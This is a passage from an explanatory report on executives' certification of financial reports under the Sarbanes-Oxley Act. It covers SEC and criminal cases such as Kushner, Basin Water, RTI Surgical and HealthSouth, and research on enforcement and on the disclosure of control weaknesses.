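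Kushner read nothing in either the SEC's version of events or Griesa's. In the SEC's version, he trusted a colleague's word about a document he thought was finished. Griesa's version has him knowing that the document was unfinished, but relying on an arrangement that his signature would be used only with the auditors' approval. That arrangement sounds more prudent, but it failed within a few hours.

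The arrangement failed because the condition was unwritten and only a few people knew about it. The signed pages looked the same whether or not the auditors had approved, and once Kushner had handed them over, whoever was finishing the report decided whether to use them. DiLorenzo made that decision at 9:43, after two objections from auditors, and no procedure required him to go back to Kushner. If the company had needed a new signature at that point, Kushner would have had a reason to ask whether the auditors were done, and a call to Bukzin would have answered the question. Investors saw an ordinary certificate and could not tell that its signer had meant it to take effect only if the auditors approved.

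Signing early also makes it very hard for one statement in the certificate to be true. The officer states that he has reviewed "this" report, but the version that the company would file did not yet exist on the afternoon of May 20. An officer who has to sign ahead of time can fix this by reading the final text and confirming that her signature may be attached to it. Nothing in either account suggests that Kushner did so. His statement that he had reviewed the report would have been false even if every figure had been right.

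### The colleague who did not sign

The SEC also sued Angel, alleging that his main job on public filings was to work with the auditors and check the documents before they reached Kushner and DiLorenzo. Griesa dismissed all the claims against Angel without a trial.

On the claim that Angel had himself committed fraud, Griesa applied the federal appeals court in New York's rule that only someone who actually makes a false statement can be liable as the main violator. Angel had not signed the report or prepared or reviewed the figures, and he had nothing to do with the auditors' forged signatures.

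The SEC argued in the alternative that Angel had helped others to commit fraud, and that recklessness was enough for this because a director owes special duties to shareholders. Griesa held that the statute then in force required knowledge, though Congress extended it to recklessness in 2010. He added that Angel had not been reckless either, because when he received Bukzin's warning he checked with DiLorenzo and relied on the answer. This is the most debatable part of the opinion, since Bukzin was the auditor and DiLorenzo was the executive who wanted to file. Angel may have been careless not to call Bukzin, but he was hardly reckless, since he had at least asked somebody.

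Griesa's last reason was that even if Angel had told Kushner the papers were fine to sign, this would not have contributed substantially to the fraud, because Kushner would have signed anyway. Kushner's habit of signing papers unread thus helped to clear Angel, who had brought them to him. When the person at the top of an organisation signs whatever arrives, it becomes difficult to hold anyone below responsible for misleading the signer.

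Kushner and DiLorenzo, who did sign, both settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Kushner paid a $60,000 penalty and accepted a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to the SEC's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., et al* (2005). The company had to appoint a new chief executive and finance chief, form an independent audit committee, give independent directors a majority on its board, and hire a consultant to examine its controls. The SEC called these requirements an unusual departure from its policy of limited intrusion in corporate governance, and noted that the board by then consisted only of Kushner and DiLorenzo. DiLorenzo settled two years later, paying $25,000 and accepting a three-year ban, according to the SEC's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., et al* (2007).

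### Basin Water: the certificate has to be true

Because both signers settled, no judge had to decide whether signing a false certificate breaks Rule 13a-14 itself. The rule requires officers to sign and file a certificate in a set form, but it does not expressly require the certificate to be true. An officer could therefore argue that signing and filing the form satisfies the rule, even if a false certificate might be evidence of fraud under other laws.

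Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, made that argument and at first succeeded. The company, which treated water in California, restated its accounts for 2006 and 2007 after both men had left. The SEC sued them in 2011, alleging a scheme to report millions of dollars of revenue that the company never realised. District judge Manuel Real ruled before trial that Rule 13a-14 did not allow the SEC to sue over certificates that were signed but false. After a two-week trial without a jury, he found the two men not liable on any of the remaining claims, as the SEC's *Peter L. Jensen and Thomas C. Tekulve, Jr* (2014) reported.

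The SEC appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which reversed Real's decision in August 2016. Judge Clifton (2016), writing for a three-judge panel in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen*, held that Real had wrongly denied the SEC a jury trial, sent the case back for one, and rejected his reading of the rule. Cydney Posner, who writes about securities law for the firm Cooley, described the ruling as the first appeals court decision to hold that the SEC can sue officers under Rule 13a-14 for false statements in certificates that they did file.

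The panel reasoned partly from the dictionary meaning of "certify", under which a person cannot certify something that he knows to be false or is ignorant of. It also compared Rule 13a-14 with other reporting rules under the same part of the securities law, which courts read as requiring companies to file truthful reports, although their text mentions only filing. The panel concluded that officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate".

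The phrase "sufficient basis" narrows the loophole that "based on my knowledge" leaves for an officer who knows nothing. Under the Ninth Circuit's standard, she may not certify the accounts, because she has no grounds for believing they are accurate. Kushner would have failed the test under either version of how he came to sign, because he had not read the report and his auditors had told him all day that they were not finished.

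It is less clear how much would be enough, and the panel did not draw up a list. The chief executive of a retail chain who has read the draft, evaluated the controls and questioned the managers who sub-certified has a basis for signing, even if a broken data feed has corrupted every report she relied on. The standard concerns the grounds a signer has when she signs. The case would be harder if she had the same papers but noticed that inventory had doubled while sales fell, and did not ask why.

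### What the signer has to know

That harder case depends on which state of mind makes a false certificate a violation, a question the panel's majority expressly left open. According to an article on JD Supra, a website for law firms' publications, the majority did so because neither side had argued the point and the appeal could be decided without it.

In his concurrence in *US Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), Judge Carlos Bea agreed with the result but thought the court should have limited its new rule to officers who knew that their certificate was false or were reckless about it. He argued that an inaccurate certificate is not always a "false" one, because dictionaries give "false" a sense that involves deceit as well as one that means merely incorrect. He also reasoned that the company is the one that files a misleading report, so an officer who certifies it is in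 substance helping the company to break the law, and helping requires at least recklessness.

Bea's view has some merit. If a mistake were enough for a lawsuit, an officer could be sued over accounts she had examined carefully because two colluding clerks had deceived her. The certificate's words "based on my knowledge" weigh against that result. But Bea's test would also excuse an executive who carelessly skims the report and misses the doubled inventory. The majority's phrase leaves more room for a case against that executive, since a hurried reading might not be a sufficient basis for signing. The two standards agree about someone like Kushner but differ over signers who did some checking, but too little.

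The question matters less for statements about the signer's own conduct. In July 2014 the SEC (2014) charged Marc Sherman and Edward Cummings, the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a computer-equipment seller whose officers allegedly hid control deficiencies from its auditors. Staff had been moving stock without proper records, and according to JD Supra the company also accounted for its inventory improperly to borrow faster under a credit line. It later went bankrupt. In the simplest charge against Sherman, the SEC alleged that he had not taken part in evaluating internal controls, although management's report on those controls stated that he had.

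An officer can hardly be mistaken about whether he took part in an evaluation, and a regulator can check his claim by looking for meetings, notes and emails, without first showing that any figure was wrong. Companies may not have seen this risk. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2014), commenting on the charges, warned that people tend to treat management's report on controls as boilerplate and advised companies to make sure theirs was truthful. Cummings settled, but Sherman's case went to a separate proceeding, so this report treats the charge against him only as an allegation.

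### RTI Surgical: an officer who knew

An August 2026 ruling concerned a chief executive who had plenty of information. Brian Hutchison ran RTI Surgical, a maker of surgical implants, from 2001 to 2016, and had earlier worked as an accountant and internal auditor. RTI's big customers ordered about three months ahead, and RTI normally counted revenue on the day it shipped. When a quarter looked weak, it could ship the next quarter's orders early and count the revenue in the current one. RTI did this regularly in 2015 and 2016. Each early shipment left a gap in the following quarter, which RTI had to fill the same way. Without early shipments, it would have missed its published revenue forecast in four of the six quarters in dispute.

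Shipping early is proper if the customer agrees. In at least six cases the customer had not agreed in advance, and RTI counted the revenue anyway. In March 2016 it sent Synthes, a medical-device company, $1.6 million of goods that were due in April and May. Synthes complained and considered returning them. RTI offered a discount and closed its books on April 7 without an answer. Hutchison certified the quarterly report even though he had followed the dispute by email and knew that accounting rules did not allow RTI to count a shipment the customer had not accepted.

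In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Hutchison* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the SEC on most of its claims without a trial, writing that no reasonable jury could find Hutchison less than "extremely reckless". Hutchison argued that the six shipments made up only 1 to 3 percent of a quarter's revenue, and that the customers had kept the goods and paid for them. Leon answered that investors would have wanted to know how RTI was meeting its forecasts, whether or not the customers had agreed. In *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded from the case that a company may have to disclose a practice even if the accounting for it is correct.

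Leon also held that Hutchison had violated Rule 13a-14, since he had certified the reports while he "knew or was extremely reckless in not knowing" that they left this information out. That finding would satisfy Bea's test, so Leon did not need to decide whether a lesser degree of fault would be enough. His opinion also gives the other side some support, because he followed earlier decisions that negligence is enough to violate a related rule, which forbids officers to mislead their accountants. Hutchison had signed letters to RTI's auditor, Deloitte, stating that the accounts complied with the rules.

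Hutchison's other main defence was that he had relied on professionals, including the finance chief, the controller, the audit committee and Deloitte. Most chief executives would need this defence if their certificates turned out to be wrong. Leon rejected it because an executive can rely on an adviser only if the adviser has the material facts. Hutchison had not told the controller, the board, the audit committee or Deloitte what was happening with the early shipments. The finance chief had known, and later settled with the SEC over similar conduct.

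Leon, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, treated a separate $7.2 million sale to another customer differently. Hutchison had described that sale to the board and asked the finance chief whether RTI needed to disclose it separately. The finance chief told him he knew for sure that it did not. Leon held that a jury could believe Hutchison had acted honestly in this sale, and left the question for trial. Hutchison has no such defence for the shipments he kept from the board, even though the same finance chief advised him.

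### Repayment without fault

In the Basin Water appeal, the Ninth Circuit also decided who must repay a bonus under Section 304. Judge Real had held that officers owe repayment only if their own misconduct caused the company to restate its accounts. The SEC had long argued that officers owe it even if they did nothing wrong themselves, as it did against Maynard Jenkins of CSK Auto. Most trial judges who considered the issue had agreed with the SEC, but no appeals court had ruled on it.

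The panel held that misconduct by the company is enough to require repayment. Posner recounts that the panel treated repayment as a way to return money the officer should not keep, not as a punishment. An executive whose bonus depended on inflated revenue has gained from the inflation even if someone else arranged it without telling him. Bea objected that the majority had again left "misconduct" undefined. He read it as an intentional violation of a law or company standard, which any employee could commit in the course of the job. On his reading, an honest bookkeeping error would not trigger repayment, however large the restatement.

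Both men settled in September 2017, before the case reached a jury, without admitting the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (2017) ordered Jensen to repay $1,551,077 under Section 304, pay a $130,000 penalty, and stay out of senior posts at public companies for three years. Tekulve's judgment, signed by Real (2017), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al*, imposed the same penalty and a one-year ban, and ordered him to repay $1,200 under Section 304.

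These sums were negotiated, but the gap between the two repayments is consistent with how the section works. Repayment depends on an officer's incentive pay and share sales, while a penalty depends on what he did, so one signer can owe more than a thousand times as much in repayment as another whose penalty is identical. An officer who received no bonus and sold no shares owes no repayment. Repayment can also cover more than 12 months. Hutchison certified several faulty reports, each with its own 12-month period, and Leon ordered him to return his incentive pay and share profits from March 2016 to August 2017.

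## HealthSouth: the chief executive who said he did not know

Kushner, Jensen and Hutchison faced civil cases, which can end in payments and bans but not in prison. Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face criminal charges under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. His trial in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2005 was the first test of Section 906 before a jury. HealthSouth ran about 1,800 rehabilitation hospitals, surgery centres and clinics, and reported revenue of $4 billion for 2001. Prosecutors put the fraud at about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. Both sides agreed that the company's accounts were false, so the jury had to decide whether Scrushy had known about the fraud.

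### How the accountants filled the "hole"

The SEC described the method in its March 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*. Each quarter, senior officers showed Scrushy how the company's real earnings compared with what Wall Street analysts expected. If earnings fell short, the SEC alleged, he told them to "fix it", and the senior accountants held what they called a "family meeting" to choose the false entries. Reeves (2005) reports in *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud* that they called the shortfall the "hole" and the numbers that filled it "dirt" or "pixie dust".

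Many of the false entries went into an account called the contractual adjustment. Suppose a hospital bills $1,000 for a treatment and expects the insurer to pay $600. The $400 difference is the contractual adjustment, which the company subtracts from its billings to calculate revenue. If an accountant records $350 instead, reported revenue rises by $50 even though the hospital has treated no more patients. Because the adjustment is an estimate, the change leaves few records.

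The books still have to balance, so $50 of false profit needs $50 of false assets or a matching cut in what the company reports that it owes. The accountants added imaginary property and equipment to the books of individual facilities, under the label "AP Summary". By September 2002, about $800 million of HealthSouth's assets, a tenth of the total, did not exist.

The SEC alleged that the accountants knew the outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount, and designed these entries to stay below it. HealthSouth's size made this easier, because $800 million spread evenly over 1,800 facilities and the 15 quarters from the start of 1999 comes to about $30,000 per facility each quarter. The accountants also varied the amounts, since identical increases would have looked suspicious. When the auditors questioned one addition, the accountants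 altered a real invoice from another facility to support it. When the auditors asked for lists of assets, the accountants replaced "AP Summary" with the names of specific items that the facilities did not own.

Testing only large items is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, because some of those will be large, but it works badly against people who know the threshold. HealthSouth's internal auditors did not make up for this weakness, because they reviewed the facilities' figures but not the consolidated accounts, which headquarters put together by hand.

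HealthSouth originally reported a pre-tax profit of $434 million for 2001. The SEC first estimated the true figure at $9 million. After a forensic investigation that cost more than $250 million, the company instead reported a loss of $191 million for the year, according to Accounting Today.

### What the prospect of signing changed

In June 2002, a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to swear to the accuracy of their latest reports. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth's senior officers discussed their worries about this with Scrushy, who agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in future. On August 14 he swore that the 2001 report contained no untrue statement of a material fact.

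Two weeks later HealthSouth announced that new Medicare billing guidance would cut its annual earnings by about $175 million, though its own staff had estimated $20 million to $30 million. According to the SEC, the company exaggerated the effect to lower analysts' expectations, so that it would have a smaller gap to fill with false profits. If that is right, the prospect of signing made the people involved want to end the fraud, but without correcting the old figures, because that would have meant admitting it.

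Something similar happened at DVI, a Pennsylvania finance company that hid bad loans. ThinkAdvisor's *A Tale of Certification Anxiety* (2004) quotes an April 2003 memo in which the finance chief, Steven Garfinkel, told his chief executive that the "hole has taken on unimagined size and consequences". Garfinkel was alarmed because the next quarterly report had to be certified. He later pleaded guilty to false certification.

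### The vagueness challenge

Prosecutors first charged Scrushy with 85 counts and later cut them to 58, including three for wilful false certification under Section 906. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss those three because the section was, they said, unconstitutionally vague. They argued that ordinary people could not tell from it when a report "fairly presents" a company's condition "in all material respects", and that certifying something wilfully is not in itself a crime.

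Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the challenge in November 2004, in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*. She reasoned that these phrases have long histories in accounting and securities law, and that Congress may use such terms without attaching a number. She also compared certifying to signing a tax return, which is innocent in itself but has been a felony since 1954 when someone wilfully signs a return they do not believe.

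Bowdre's ruling let the charges proceed but held the prosecutors to a demanding standard, taken from their own summary of what they had to prove. They had to show that Scrushy knew the report contained materially false information, knew that the law forbade him to certify it, and specifically intended to break that law. The prosecutors acknowledged that this was a heavy burden. At one point Bowdre also explained "willfully" more loosely, as meaning intentionally and not by accident, which would exclude almost nobody who signs a certificate. Only one of the three counts reached the jury.

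### The trial

Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty by then, including all five finance chiefs who had served under Scrushy. The five testified that he had led the scheme. One of them, William Owens, had gone to the FBI in March 2003 and secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy. In PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, David Voreacos, who covered the trial for Bloomberg, said that no other recent accounting-fraud trial had included five finance chiefs who could describe discussing false accounts directly with their chief executive.

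Scrushy did not testify. His defence conceded that fraud had occurred but blamed the witnesses. It argued that Owens had led the scheme, that "rats in the accounting department" had hidden it from Scrushy as well as from the company's lawyers and auditors, and that the finance chiefs were now lying to help themselves.

The jury began deliberating on May 19, and at one point told Bowdre that it could not agree. On June 22 she replaced a juror who had fallen ill and told the jury to start again, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). Six days later, after more than 20 days of deliberation in all, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts.

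### Why it is hard to prove what a chief executive knew

The accountants at HealthSouth left behind altered invoices and false ledger entries. But a chief executive who wants false figures does not have to write them himself. He can look at a shortfall and say "fix it", which might mean entering false figures or cutting costs. Proving which he meant requires a witness to the conversation, and the people in the room are usually those who carried out the fraud.

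The five finance chiefs who accused Scrushy had admitted to years of lying and hoped for shorter sentences. Having five of them helped less than it seems, just as three checks on revenue add little if they all use the same faulty table. The finance chiefs had worked together, pleaded guilty to the same scheme and had the same reason to please the prosecutors. A juror who decided that one of them had accused Scrushy for that reason could easily discount the other four.

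Scrushy never mentioned fraud directly on the recordings, so they did not settle whether he knew about it. He warned Owens that going public would bring everyone down, and he asked whether Owens was wearing a wire. These remarks suggest guilt, although he might have been talking about a problem he had only just discovered.

Evidence of how carefully the accountants had deceived the auditors also helped both sides. Prosecutors used it in their case, and the defence could reply that people who fooled professional auditors could fool a chief executive too. This reply becomes more plausible as the layers of preparation below the signer increase.

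The Section 302 certificate's statements about controls might have helped the prosecutors, but the certificate came into force two days after Scrushy stepped down as chief executive in August 2002. He returned to the post the following January.

A 2003 law-review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for making recklessness a crime too. Under such a law, prosecutors could have argued that even if Scrushy never ordered a false entry, he ignored obvious signs of one. But executives would also risk prison depending on how a jury later judged the warnings they had received, and many would probably respond by collecting more signatures from subordinates.

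### Explaining the verdict

Many lawyers outside Alabama blamed the jury. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy*, John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, predicted that a jury with some business experience in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. Scrushy had given more than $20 million to charity, much of it locally. Shortly before his indictment he joined a predominantly black church, and he preached at churches around Birmingham in the months before the verdict. Seven of the twelve jurors were black, but jurors told reporters that race had played no part.

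The eight jurors who spoke to the press gave a different reason. They said they had not believed the key witnesses and had seen little solid evidence tying Scrushy to the fraud. This is not conclusive, because people seldom admit to sympathy for a defendant. But a judge had said much the same two years earlier, in May 2003, when the SEC tried to keep Scrushy's assets frozen. According to a Washington Post article reposted by the University of Wollongong, she wrote that evidence of his involvement was lacking, that the finance chiefs who testified were not credible, and that the recording was "ambivalent at best". She had heard only part of the evidence, but she reached her view without the influence of a church or a television show.

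Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer, went too far when she told the Los Angeles Times that the verdict showed the Act lacked the teeth Congress had intended. The jury also rejected charges of conspiracy and fraud that had nothing to do with certificates. As lawyers said in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, a jury that believed Scrushy knew of the fraud would have convicted him of false certification as a matter of course. One of them also thought that the certification question got lost in a 37-page verdict form.

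The best-supported explanation for Scrushy's acquittal is that jurors doubted the witnesses, and his local standing may have made them readier to do so. Congress had wanted to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance, but it made false certification a crime only if the executive knows the report is false. Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which nobody disputed. To prove he knew they were false, prosecutors needed the same witnesses they would have needed without the signature.

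### The civil judgment

Four years later, in June 2009, another court in Birmingham reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Allwin Horn, who heard a shareholders' suit without a jury, found that Scrushy "knew of and participated in" the false reports, according to Insurance Journal's *HealthSouth CEO Scrushy Ordered to Pay Shareholders $2.9 Billion* (2009). This time Scrushy testified, and denied knowing of any fraud. Horn found it "inherently incredible" that a chief executive could miss a fraud of this size for almost seven years.

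The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, reports that Horn dealt with witnesses he called "six testifying felons" by relying partly on Scrushy himself, who had testified in an earlier case about what financial information a chief executive must receive. Horn called this an "unwitting confession", because anyone who received that information would have noticed a billion dollars going astray. The inference depends on the size of the sum, and would be much weaker against the head of a retail chain who failed to notice that $90 million of refrigerator sales had been recorded in the wrong quarter.

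Horn set the damages at $3.115 billion, including nearly $1 billion of interest, and subtracted earlier judgments to reach $2,876,103,000. Alabama's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in January 2011, as The Birmingham News' *Appeal denied* (2011) reported.

The two outcomes do not contradict each other. In a civil case the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who thought it 80 percent likely that Scrushy knew should find against him in a civil case and would probably acquit him in a criminal one. The civil suit also differed in other ways. Judge Horn decided it himself after hearing Scrushy cross-examined, and it also covered Scrushy's private dealings with the company.

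A court ordered Scrushy, without a full trial, to return his bonuses for 1997 to 2002 on the ground of unjust enrichment, according to Quimbee's *Scrushy v. Tucker*. He also settled with the SEC in 2007 for $81 million, of which only $3.5 million was a penalty.

Scrushy did go to prison, but in a case unrelated to HealthSouth's accounts or his certificates. In June 2006 a jury in Montgomery convicted him of paying $500,000 for a seat on a state hospital board, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Alabama Governor Don Siegelman, Former HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Convicted* (2006).

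### Convictions for false certification

Prosecutors have won other cases. Two of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to charges that included violating the Act. Garfinkel of DVI was sentenced to 30 months in prison and ordered to repay $51 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *30-month term for DVI Inc.'s ex-officer* (2007).

In June 2017, a New York jury convicted Brian Block, the finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners ("ARCP") Found Guilty*, Block typed baseless figures into the spreadsheet behind the quarterly report in his office, with two colleagues present. He then certified, among other things, that he had told the auditors of any fraud involving management. The SEC's *In the Matter of Brian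 S. Block, CPA* (2018) lists convictions at both levels of the Section 906 crime and under Rule 13a-14, so a false Section 302 certificate can also lead to a criminal conviction. Block received an 18-month prison sentence.

Chief executives have also been convicted at trial. Cary Lee Peterson ran RVPlus, a tiny company that claimed a $1.8 billion contract with a Nigerian state ministry. He reported that the company was owed millions of dollars under the contract, although his auditors had warned him that this was improper. A jury convicted him of securities fraud and two counts of false certification, and he was sentenced to 52 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Microcap Company CEO Sentenced to 52 Months in Prison for Securities Fraud*. James Miller, the finance chief of Barrett Business Services, received a much shorter sentence of 15 days after pleading guilty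 in 2022 to certifying a false annual report, according to the Camas-Washougal Post-Record's *Washougal man gets prison time for falsifying accounting entries*.

Garfinkel, Block and Miller had falsified figures themselves or told others to do it, and a written record showed that Peterson had been warned. Prosecutors could use this evidence to show what the men knew. None of them was the head of a large company who said that his finance staff had deceived him.

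A prosecution for false certification can also fail because the government cannot prove that the statement was false. In 2018, a jury convicted David Gibson, the finance chief of Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, of charges that included false certification. The case concerned how the bank reported past-due loans. A federal appeals court reversed the convictions in 2021. According to Paul Hastings, the law firm that defended him, the court held that when a reporting rule is ambiguous, prosecutors must prove that a statement was false under every objectively reasonable reading of the rule.

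## What two decades of certificates and control reports show

Regulators and prosecutors act on very few certificates. The United States has about 4,000 public companies, according to Cunningham's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). Two officers at each company sign a Section 302 certificate four times a year, for a total of roughly 32,000 certificates annually. Researchers have studied how often the SEC pursues false certificates, whether the accompanying control reports give investors any warning, and how share prices moved when executives first had to swear to their accounts. They have found it much harder to determine whether signing makes executives more careful, which is what Congress wanted from the certificate.

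### How often the SEC enforces the certificate

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) is the first study of how the SEC enforces Rule 13a-14, which requires the Section 302 certificate. It found fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule from 2020 to 2024. Officers signed around 160,000 certificates in those five years, so the SEC brought at most one such action for about every 6,700 certificates. By comparison, it brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024.

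Most certificates are probably true, so a low rate of actions doesn't prove neglect. Restatements make a better comparison, and Cunningham reports that public companies disclosed 479 of them in 2024. Many corrected honest mistakes, which an officer can certify without lying. But fewer than five actions a year is still small compared with several hundred restatements.

In over 20 years, the SEC has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and apparently only one solely because an officer knowingly certified something false. Otherwise, false certification was an extra charge in another case, usually one for fraud. According to *Unflexed Muscle*, the Steinbergs' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, certification has little or no effect on whether the SEC starts a case or how the case ends. The SEC does settle claims of negligent certification, but it sues for fraud if the officer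 refuses to settle, so certification serves mainly as a lesser charge for use in negotiations.

Most of the officers the SEC charges under Rule 13a-14 run small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe enforcement against the chiefs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, as "nearly nonexistent". They attribute this to a deliberate policy choice and consider negligence cases easy to win. But that assumes the rule covers negligence, which the Ninth Circuit left open in the Basin Water case. An SEC lawyer could reasonably prefer a fraud charge, where the law is settled. Small companies are also easier targets, since a chief executive with a dozen staff can't plausibly claim that layers of managers kept her from knowing what was in the accounts. Enron and WorldCom, which led Congress to require the certificate, were among the largest companies in the country,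 but the SEC seldom uses it against companies of that kind.

Enforcement of all kinds has since fallen. The SEC reported 456 actions in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). Actions against public companies and their subsidiaries fell more steeply, from 56 to 16, according to a count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research and New York University, cited in Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). That was the fewest since their records began in fiscal 2010, and only eight of the 16 concerned what companies had reported or disclosed.

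A government shutdown in October and November 2025 explains part of the fall. But Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) counts only 60 actions of all kinds from April to June 2026, long after the shutdown, 58 percent below the average for those months in earlier years. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC explained the previous year's results by saying it had turned its attention to fraud cases, which often take two years or more to build. If that is right, the numbers should recover by about 2028.

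Accounting cases had already become rarer. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*, the SEC brought 68 percent fewer accounting and auditing actions in 2025 than in 2024. In August 2026, however, it set up a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, with its own lawyers and accountants, to pursue accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors (Umesh, 2026, *SEC forms enforcement unit to tackle accounting and auditing fraud*). The share of company cases that also named individuals was higher in fiscal 2026 than in any of the previous ten years. An executive who falsifies revenue may therefore face no less risk than before.

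The outlook is different for an executive who never evaluated her controls but whose figures happen to be right. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement leaders consistently place reporting and control failures in a different tier from fraud. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, objects that the SEC spent decades enforcing preventive rules as well. The certificate's statements about controls are also preventive, because an officer can violate them before anyone falsifies a figure. If the SEC acts only after fraud occurs, it loses most of the benefit of including them.

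### Whether control reports give warning

When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check whether its earlier control reports mentioned the weakness that allowed the error. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, did this for companies whose misstatements stemmed from weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness during the period they later restated, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report a weakness, perhaps because they had the most to lose. Large companies and those with a large audit firm were also less likely to report one. Companies that had recently changed managers were more likely to, possibly because new managers can blame the problem on their predecessors.

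These results rely on hindsight. A weakness that is obvious after a restatement may have been invisible a year earlier, so the study cannot distinguish companies that hid a weakness from those that never found it. Investors received no warning in either case, but only officers who knew about the weakness knowingly signed a false certification.

Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied a larger group. Global Compliance News reports their figures for 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before they announced the restatement. Of the other 525, 314 disclosed one afterwards. The remaining 211 never reported a weakness, and some of them may not have had one. If all 659 companies had weak controls, 20 percent reported them before announcing the restatement, but the share rises to 30 percent if only the 448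 that ever reported a weakness had one.

Companies do not seem to have improved since. Cunningham cites figures for 2013 to 2022 from the Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms. Depending on the year, between 8 and 26 percent of the control reports issued before a serious restatement mentioned at least one of the accounting problems behind it. In most years, 50 to 60 percent of the reports issued after the restatement disclosed a material weakness.

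A weakness that a company does report is still worth taking seriously. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) describes research that treats reported weaknesses as an early sign of fraud. One of the researchers, Matthew Ege, said that it should make legislators "think extra hard" before cutting back the auditor's attestation. His finding is compatible with the low disclosure rates, as an invented example of 1,000 companies can show:

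| | Later restate | Do not restate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a weakness | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Reported none | 40 | 910 | 950 |

Of the 50 companies that reported a weakness, 20 percent go on to restate their accounts, compared with about 4 percent of the others. An investor who reads about a weakness therefore has good reason to worry. But 40 of the 50 restatements come from companies that reported no weakness, so a clean control report is only modestly reassuring. Similarly, a chief executive deciding whether to sign should look into any weakness her staff report, but she learns much less if they report none.

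### Whether the SEC and investors punish silence

More companies would presumably report weak controls if keeping quiet were risky. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) looked for that risk by comparing what happened to companies after they restated their accounts. They found no sign that companies that had kept quiet fared worse. Shareholder lawsuits and changes of management and auditor were more likely at companies that had reported a weakness beforehand. The pattern for SEC sanctions was similar but weaker. The pattern also held among cases with signs of deliberate misstatement, where they again found "no evidence of enforcement of SOX 404", as quoted by the American Accounting Association.

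Their explanation is that a company that reports a weakness can no longer plead ignorance. If a retail chain discloses in March that it cannot reliably tell when customers receive their refrigerators, and has to correct its revenue in September, shareholders who sue can use the disclosure to show that its managers knew about the danger. A chain with the same problem that said its controls were effective can claim that the error was a surprise. Companies that reported weaknesses may also have had more serious ones than companies that didn't, which would explain some of the lawsuits. But if the first explanation is even partly right, the law discourages companies from reporting weaknesses openly, as Congress wanted them to do.

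The SEC could change this without a new law. The three researchers point out that federal law already forbids companies from making untrue statements about material facts, and they think this ban covers a false report on controls. The SEC could enforce it against companies that knew about a weakness and concealed it, and seek smaller penalties from companies that had disclosed theirs.

Many small companies admit to weak controls anyway. Among companies exempt from the auditor's attestation, managers judged their controls ineffective in 27.4 percent of reports for 2007, according to Cunningham. The figure peaked at 42.4 percent in 2014 and has stayed near 40 percent since. A company with three people in its accounts department often cannot have one person approve what another has entered, and its managers may see little shame in saying so. Large companies lack this excuse, which could be one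 reason those in Rice and Weber's sample were less forthcoming.

### Managers' statements compared with auditors' opinions

Researchers disagree about whether officers' own statements under Section 302 or auditors' opinions under Section 404(b) are more useful.

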